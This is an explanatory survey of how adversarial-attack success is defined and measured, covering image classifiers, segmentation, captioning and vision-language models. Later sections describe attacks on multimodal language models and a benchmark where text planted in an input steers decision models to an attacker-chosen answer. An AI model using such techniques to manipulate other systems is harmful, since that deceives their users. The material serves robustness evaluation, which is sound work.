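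An attack that starts from a real picture starts far from the original image. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) points out that methods which carefully trace the boundary use up their queries while the image is still far from the original. Its attack uses the edges in the image to cover much of the distance early, and it beat HopSkipJumpAttack and several newer methods with fewer than 1,000 queries.

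*HopSkipJumpAttack* gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original for both goals on the same models:

| Dataset | Any error, 1,000 queries | Random target, 1,000 queries | Any error, 20,000 queries | Random target, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.46 | 3.26 | 1.48 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | 9.75 | 71.99 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

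On ImageNet, the targeted attack's images were still further from the originals after 20,000 queries than the untargeted attack's were after 1,000. The number of classes seems to matter a lot. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, and both networks were 20-layer ResNets, but after 1,000 queries the targeted attack's distance from the original was 4.5 times the untargeted attack's on CIFAR-10 and about 30 times on CIFAR-100.

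With gradients, Carlini and Wagner needed about twice the distance for a random target as for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, and three times on ImageNet. With only labels, the ratios after 20,000 queries are 1.6 and 13. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing the gradients widens the gap mainly when there are many classes and the search hasn't converged. The ImageNet search had not converged even after 25,000 queries. According to the label-only paper, an arbitrary starting picture may also trap the search in a poor solution.

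### Borrowing another model's gradients

Attackers can save queries by using their own model to find promising changes to the input. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared 29 query attacks for both targeted and untargeted goals. It found that one score-based attack and one label-only attack were the best of their kind for both goals, and both used this method.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a targeted attack that succeeded on 93.71% of ImageNet images against a DenseNet-169, with an average of 2.12 queries. Some older attacks stayed below 13% with hundreds of queries. Against DeiT-Base, a transformer, the new attack succeeded on 64.05% with about 60 queries. These query counts leave out nearly all the work, because the attacker trains a diffusion model before the first query. Still, the results show that targeted attacks do not always need the large query counts in the earlier tables.

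### Opportunistic target selection

Aiming for a specific wrong class can also help an attacker who doesn't care which error the model makes. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) start with an attack that only lowers the correct class's probability. After a few steps, they check which wrong class is most probable, and from then on the attack raises that class's probability. Any error still counts as a success, so the goal remains untargeted.

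The tests used five undefended ImageNet models with 100 images each, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three score-based attacks. SimBA tries one small pattern at a time and keeps it if the score improves. Bandits estimates gradients. Square Attack used cross-entropy loss instead of its usual margin loss. For comparison, an "oracle" version aimed from the start at the class that the ordinary untargeted run ended up in, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance.

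| Attack and model | Untargeted | Opportunistic target | Oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| SimBA, all five | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Square Attack, ResNet-50 | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Square Attack, all five | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Bandits, ResNet-50 | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Bandits, all five | 37% | 34% | 35% |

If a failed run counts as using its full allowance of steps, committing to a target class reduced the average number of steps by 29.5% for Square Attack and 4.8% for SimBA, but increased it by 3.7% for Bandits. The 43% reduction in the paper's abstract is for ResNet-50 alone.

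Which class an attack targets matters more than whether it commits to a target. When the target was a random wrong class, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the ordinary untargeted runs. Targeting the clean image's second-ranked class from the start worked almost as well as waiting to commit to a target.

Much of the gain from an opportunistic target comes from compensating for a weak loss. In a longer test on ResNet-50, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 85.0% of images, and on 98.0% with an opportunistic target. With its usual margin loss, it reached 98.7% with or without an opportunistic target, and in fewer steps on average. The margin loss already tracks the leading wrong class, so an opportunistic target is mostly useful for attacks that can't use that loss.

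The advantage disappeared on two adversarially trained ImageNet models. On 50 images, SimBA succeeded on 22–28% and Square Attack on 56–70%, with no significant difference between the untargeted, opportunistic and oracle versions. Tariolle and Yger explain that the robust ResNet-50 mostly either misclassified an image within 100 steps or never did, which left few cases where a better direction could help. The three versions of Square Attack failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, which were nearly the same each time.

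Fifty images are too few to detect a gain of a point or two. The method also targets only one class, whereas the white-box gains on robust models came from trying several classes in turn. So the result doesn't show that a multi-targeted black-box search would fail on robust models.

### Why an error transfers more easily than a class

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate model they control to alter an image, then gives the image to the victim model. The attack transfers as an untargeted attack if the victim model misclassifies the image at all, but as a targeted attack only if the victim model assigns it the class the attacker chose.

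The toy photograph from earlier has logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 0.5 for ship. On the surrogate, an attack aimed at "ship" lowers cat by 0.8 and raises ship by 3.6, so ship becomes the highest at 4.1. If the victim starts with the same logits but they shift only half as much, they become 3.7 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 2.3 for ship. The victim then predicts "dog", which is an error but not the one the attack targeted. This is consistent with Ozbulak and colleagues' results, in which most of the errors that transferred from their targeted attacks landed on one of the image's runner-up classes.

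In 2016, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one ImageNet network easily caused errors in others, but almost never made them predict the attacker's chosen class. Attacking several surrogate networks at once made the chosen class transfer more often. Wang, Ge and colleagues reran this ensemble attack and more than a hundred others in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), using 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the success rates on two transformers, Swin and ViT. The ensemble attack used four convolutional networks as surrogates, while the other attacks used only a ResNet-50.

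| Attack | Swin, any error | Swin, chosen class | ViT, any error | ViT, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's ensemble | 65.3% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| BFA (distorts inner features) | 82.3% | 4.6% | 52.7% | 1.0% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates image blocks) | 84.7% | 29.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T (learns which transformations to combine) | 86.4% | 84.3% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

Some of the gap in the first three rows comes from failures on the surrogate, ResNet-50. BFA reached its target there for only 24.8% of images, so it had few successes to transfer. The gap isn't due to a shorter targeted search, since the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10.

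L2T almost closes the gap on Swin. It computes gradients on transformed versions of the image, so the result depends less on the quirks of one network. Wang and colleagues conclude that transformation methods designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed to cause any error. But L2T, which was designed to cause any error, has the highest targeted average of all, 56.6% over 13 models and defences.

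Targeted attacks almost never transferred to the benchmark's adversarially trained model. L2T's targeted success rate was 0.2%, and nearly every other attack's was between 0% and 0.3%. L2T's untargeted success rate on this model was 48.6%, but even the weakest attacks reached about 38–40%, probably because the count includes images the model misclassified before any attack.

The one exception is an attack called OPS, whose listed targeted success rate is 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 13–34% on the undefended models. This reversal is odd. The 45.2% is close to the adversarially trained model's ordinary error rate, so it may include all errors instead of only those that hit the target.

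### One benchmark, four levels of access

Dong and colleagues tested untargeted attacks and targeted attacks, with a random target for each image, in white-box, transfer, score-based and label-only settings. They calculated the untargeted success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but calculated the targeted rate over all images.

The table shows some of their untargeted results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured as accuracy under attack. BIM is PGD without the random start, and NATTACK is a score-based attack that learns which random changes tend to cause errors.

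| Model | White-box (BIM) | Transfer (BIM) | Scores (NES) | Scores (NATTACK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

The networks' robustness ranking changes with the attacker's access. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network. It looks best against NES, probably because the noise spoils the attack's gradient estimates, but it is much weaker against a white-box attack. The undefended network looks as robust as the adversarially trained one against transfer attacks, although white-box and score-based attacks break it completely.

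It is less clear whether the ranking of defences also changes with the attack's goal. Dong and colleagues plot the targeted results in an appendix but don't discuss whether the defences rank in the same order under targeted and untargeted attacks, and none of their five main findings compares the two.

### Reading a low targeted transfer rate

A targeted transfer rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within the same budget, because a failed attack may have missed a change to the input that would have worked. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, like most black-box attacks, are not guaranteed to succeed.

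This bound can be very loose. Liu's ensemble attack made Swin predict the attacker's chosen class on 0.9% of images, while L2T, using the same images and budget, did so on 84.3%.

The success rate of transfer attacks also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. *BlackboxBench* tested untargeted transfer between all pairs of 12 undefended models. None of the models withstood an attack built on itself, but success on other models varied widely, and similar designs didn't reliably predict it. For example, attacks transferred well between Swin and ConvNeXt, which work on different principles. Similarity between the perturbations that attacks produced on the two models predicted success better than similarity of design.

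A low transfer success rate is still useful to someone defending against a narrow kind of attacker. If the makers of a malware scanner keep the model secret and block repeated queries, they may want to know how often the scanner labels a malicious file "benign" after it has been altered to fool a public model. The measured rate applies only to the surrogates and attacks they tried, and it could rise as soon as someone publishes a better transfer attack.

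## Systems that output more than one class label

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A model that labels every pixel of a photograph, or describes the photograph in a sentence, can be slightly wrong, so benchmark designers have to decide how wrong an output must be before an attack counts as a success. This choice can change a model's score severalfold.

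### Segmentation: wrong on how many pixels?

A segmentation model assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to each pixel. A photograph of 512 by 384 pixels has almost 200,000 labels, and even a good model gets some of them wrong before any attack. Evaluators average over pixels because nearly every image would fail if a single wrong pixel counted as an error.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, compared three averages. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. The other two use intersection over union (IoU), which for a single class is

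IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to the class, and FN those of the class that it misses. Class-wise mean IoU adds up these counts over the whole test set, computes one IoU per class and averages over the classes. Image-wise mean IoU computes the score separately for each image and then averages over the images.

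Suppose a test set has two photographs of 200,000 pixels each, one with a bird that covers 90,000 pixels and one with a bird that covers 1,000. Under attack, the model still labels 80,000 pixels of the large bird correctly but none of the small one, and makes no other mistakes. Pixel accuracy is 97%. The IoU for "bird" is 80,000/91,000, or 88%, if the pixels from both images are pooled. It is only 44% if IoU is computed for each image and then averaged, because the small bird then counts as much as the large one.

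Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image, as AutoAttack does for classifiers. When a system outputs more than one label, however, which attack is most damaging can depend on the measure. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, for two models trained only on attacked images.

| Measure | SEA-AT, clean | SEA-AT, attacked | SegPGD-AT, clean | SegPGD-AT, attacked |
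|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.10% | 70.57% | 79.12% | 46.15% |
| Class-wise mean IoU | 73.53% | 32.66% | 23.27% | 5.88% |
| Image-wise mean IoU | 75.11% | 12.89% | 36.10% | 13.31% |

SEA-AT looks more than five times as robust as SegPGD-AT by the class-wise measure, but slightly less robust by the image-wise one. Halmosi and colleagues explain that SEA-AT protects large objects at the expense of small ones. In one of their examples, the attack deletes several small birds but leaves most of a large one.

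SEA-AT's pixel accuracy of 70.57% is also lower than a program would score by labelling every pixel "background". Background makes up 74% of the pixels in this test set, so that program would score 74% with or without an attack.

The choice of average made no difference for models trained on half clean and half attacked images, which earlier papers had reported to be robust. Under the ten attacks together, every such model that Halmosi and colleagues tested scored at most 0.51% on all three measures. Testing with only a weak attack can miss this failure. On street scenes, one of the ten attacks left one such model with an image-wise score of 45.29%, while another left it with 0.64%.

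A targeted attack on a segmentation model needs a target map, or at least a rule such as "no pedestrians". Halmosi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that delete some elements and leave a plausible scene. The average accuracy used to score untargeted attacks can barely change under such an attack. Erasing a pedestrian who covered 1,000 of 200,000 pixels, for example, would lower pixel accuracy by half a percentage point.

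In other image tasks, a targeted attack often succeeds if the output is close enough to the attacker's target. In visual grounding, a model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a targeted attack as successful if the model's box and the attacker's box have an IoU above 0.5. In image search, the altered image has to be the first result, or among the first five, for the attacker's text. The untargeted results for both tasks are drops in performance, which are on a different scale from the targeted success rates.

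### A worse caption or a chosen one

A captioning model writes a sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a caption y₁, …, y_T for an image x is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), summed over t from 1 to T.

An untargeted attack on an image-captioning model raises the model's loss for a correct caption, and a targeted attack lowers it for a caption the attacker has chosen. Both searches resemble those for a classifier, but an image has many correct captions, so pushing the model away from "a man on a bench" may only make it write another, such as "a person sitting outdoors".

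The number of accepted answers an attack uses may greatly affect measured robustness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a separate encoder. With its standard encoder, CLIP, LLaVA correctly answered 75.46% of questions about clean images on the VQAv2 benchmark. An attack on a single accepted answer, with a budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy to 26.34%. A stronger attack, which used several accepted answers and then attacked the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision, reduced it to 0%. The second round probably accounts for some of the difference, so the effect of the extra answers alone is unclear.

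Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tested untargeted and targeted attacks on LLaVA with four image encoders, three of them trained to resist attacks. They measured the damage from untargeted attacks with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches several human ones, where higher is better and scores can exceed 100. In the targeted test on 25 images, they tried to make the model output each of three fixed strings, one of them a request to visit a web link.

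| Encoder | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, untargeted, 4/255 | Target reached, 4/255 | CIDEr, untargeted, 8/255 | Target reached, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 3.57 | 100% | 2.41 | 100% |
| FARE | 117.26 | 35.14 | 0% | 18.03 | 12% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 34.56 | 0% | 14.96 | 2.67% |
| ViT-G | 110.40 | 76.59 | 0% | 47.12 | 0% |

At 4/255, the three robust encoders all got a perfect result in the targeted test, but the untargeted attack removed 70% of FARE's caption score and 31% of ViT-G's. The targeted attack ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 100 steps per run for the untargeted attack, so the difference is not due to a shorter targeted search.

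The 0% figures come from only 75 attempts per encoder, so the true success rates could be above zero. If the true rate were 3%, about one in ten such tests would still produce no successes.

*Robust-LLaVA* also gives the CIDEr score after the targeted attack, which corresponds to a classifier's accuracy under targeted attack. For FARE at 4/255, the score was 84.1. The attack never made the model output the target string, but the captions still seem to have become worse, though far less than under the untargeted attack. This comparison is approximate because the untargeted scores come from 500 images and the targeted score from 25.

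Targeted results also vary between studies. Malik, Naseer and Khan describe targeted attacks on FARE at 8/255 as largely successful, whereas the table gives a success rate of 12%. They had retrained FARE for larger images, which may explain the difference.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested targeted attacks on LLaVA models using six target strings with ten images each, and people judged whether the output matched the target. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, every model resisted except the one with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The robust models differed only when the budget rose to 16/255.

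The target can also be a meaning instead of a string. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attempts to make a model perceive the content of a different image. To measure success, the researchers asked the model four separate questions about the altered image and had a language model judge the answers. Their "strict" success rate excludes the free-description question because the model can present any object as the main one. A meaning is easier to hit than an exact string because many sentences can express it, but the success rate depends on the questions and the judge.

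### Flip and target success in DecisionRobust

Decision models read an instruction and some material, then return a choice, a true-or-false judgement or a score instead of free text. Software can use them to route customer requests or select a tool. The benchmark *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether text planted in the input could push such models towards a wrong answer chosen in advance.

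Flip success counts any incorrect decision, and target success counts only the attacker's chosen one. Both rates have the same denominator, the inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. The table covers up to 1,232 inputs per model and counts an input as a success if any of up to eight attempts succeeded.

| Model | Flip | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenJEV | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| AutoTrust | 64.6% | 60.7% |
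| Jev | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| Bosun | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Liquid D1 | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| KEV | 22.5% | 18.3% |

The models rank in the same order on both rates, which differ by only 4 to 7 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, by contrast, attacks caused errors on more than half of the images but reached random targets on fewer than 2%.

The gap between the flip rate and the target success rate is small partly because every attempt aimed at the target answer, so most of the errors were that answer. The flip rate therefore corresponds to 1 − accuracy under targeted attack, and a search that accepted any error from the start might have flipped more decisions. Some tasks also have only two possible answers, so any error is the target answer. When the six models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the two rates were identical for every model.

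The gap between flip rate and target rate is widest when the model gives a score on a scale. Lan and colleagues count a score as correct if it is within 0.5 of the reference, and as a target success if it is within 0.5 of the end of the scale furthest from the reference. For example, if the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the reference is 2, the target is 5. A score of 3.1 is then a flip but not a target success, while a score of 4.6 is both. On one such task, about a robot arm, Jev had a flip rate of 70.6% and a target rate of 0%. Liquid D1 had a slightly lower flip rate, 66.7%, but a target rate of 16.7%, so the order of these two models depends on the measure. The task has only 60 inputs, and each model's rates are based on fewer than that.

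Before counting an error, an evaluator must also check that the reference answer is still correct. An edit to a sentence can change its meaning, and text placed on a picture can cover the evidence. For such attacks, Lan and colleagues had two other language models answer the altered input and accepted it only if both gave the reference answer. With planted text in images, this check lowered one model's flip rate from 82.8% to 37.5% and its target rate from 73.4% to 29.7%. Some of the rejected attacks may have been valid, because the checking models can also make mistakes.

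Lan and colleagues include only inputs that the model under test answered correctly, so the denominator differs between models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use only inputs that every system under comparison answers correctly. This tests all systems on the same inputs but excludes the harder ones.

### Per input or per attempt

Suppose an evaluator makes four attempts on each of four inputs, with the following results:

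| Input | Attempts | Wrong answers | Of these, the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For three of the four inputs, at least one attempt flipped the answer, so the flip rate is 75% per input and 6/16, or 37.5%, per attempt. The target rate is 50% per input and 3/16, or about 19%, per attempt. A paper could report any of these four numbers as its "attack success rate".

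If every input receives k attempts, the rates obey

rate per attempt ≤ rate per input ≤ k · (rate per attempt).

The proof is the same as the one for targeted and untargeted rates in an earlier section, with attempts in place of wrong classes. The left half can fail if the number of attempts varies between inputs. If nine attempts on one input all succeed and a single attempt on another fails, the rate is 90% per attempt but 50% per input.

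DecisionRobust counts flips both per attempt and per input. When Lan and colleagues planted four texts in the material that Jev read, the flip rates for each text ranged from 15.2% to 31.6%, with an average of 23.0%. At least one of the four worked on 46.3% of inputs, about twice the average, and this rate fits an attacker who can keep trying. The average fits an attacker who gets only one attempt and can't know which text works best.

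For their final test on 30 models, Lan and colleagues switched to counting per attempt and selected attacks, favouring those that had fooled several models. These results aren't comparable with the ones in the table of six models. When attacks altered the input to cause any error, GLiNER2.5-Decide had an error rate of 11.4%, the lowest of the 24 models not used to select the attacks. Planted text produced the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of attempts. These two tests differed in both the goal and the type of attack, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the goal alone.

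### Success as leaving a set of acceptable outputs

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define success in a way that covers all these cases. For an input with correct output y, they fix a set S of acceptable outputs, which they call the safe output region. An altered input x′ is a successful attack if

f(x′) ∉ S.

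The goal of the attack then depends only on the choice of S:

| The attack succeeds if the model gives | Acceptable outputs S |
|---|---|
| Any wrong class | The correct class only |
| The target class t | Every class except t |
| A class from a different group | Every class in the correct group |
| An incorrect score | Scores within 0.5 of the reference |
| A segmentation with at least 99% of pixels wrong | Maps with more than 1% of pixels right |

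Let S be the set of outputs that count as a failed attack. For the toy cat photograph, S is {cat} for an untargeted attack and {cat, dog} for an attack aimed at "ship". Adding outputs to S can only remove ways to succeed. A targeted attack on captions or scores is therefore also never easier than an untargeted one, provided the targeted attack's S contains everything in the untargeted attack's S.

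The definition doesn't specify which outputs belong in S. In an experiment on MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used each model's output on the clean image, as in the earlier test on a million web images. Under this choice, an attack counts as a success even if the model misclassifies a clean 7 as a 1 and then classifies the altered image correctly.

Defining a set S of acceptable outputs reduces each attack's result to success or failure. If S contains all captions with a CIDEr score above 50, an attack that lowers a caption's score from 120 to 55 fails, while one that lowers it from 51 to 49 succeeds. Averages such as mean CIDEr or mean IoU show how far scores drop but not how many outputs became unacceptable.

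Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the definition to study many models at once. They find the smallest number of altered versions of an input that together fool a given share of a group of models, and divide it by the size of the group. If it takes four altered images to fool 17 of 20 models, the ratio for a share of 85% is 4/20 = 0.2. When they trained 20 MNIST classifiers further on labels from one shared teacher model, this ratio fell substantially, which showed that the models shared a weakness. The success rate against individual models changed little, so it would not have revealed this.

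### Prescribed outputs and forbidden sets

Benchmarks for language models mostly use one of two criteria for a successful attack. Some require the model to produce one prescribed output. Others accept any output that a judge places in a forbidden category, such as harmful replies. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

An attack that seeks any output in a forbidden set falls between targeted and untargeted attacks on image classifiers. The set can contain countless different outputs, so the attacker doesn't need a particular one, but most wrong answers lie outside it. For example, an attack that only makes an assistant reply with nonsense has failed, even though the reply is useless to the user.

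One test in *Robust-LLaVA* uses altered images and 1,200 text prompts. A classifier gave each output a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and outputs above 0.5 counted as harmful. The model produced 503 harmful outputs with the CLIP encoder, 422 with Sim-CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with ViT-G. A different threshold or classifier would change these counts, which also include any harmful outputs the model would have produced without the altered images.

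The criterion for a successful attack can affect which encoder looks safer. FARE led to fewer harmful outputs than Sim-CLIP in a test with a budget of 128/255. But in the test with prescribed strings, which used a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded in nine of 75 attempts against FARE and two against Sim-CLIP. The reversal may not come from the criterion alone, because the budgets differed and the second test had few successes.
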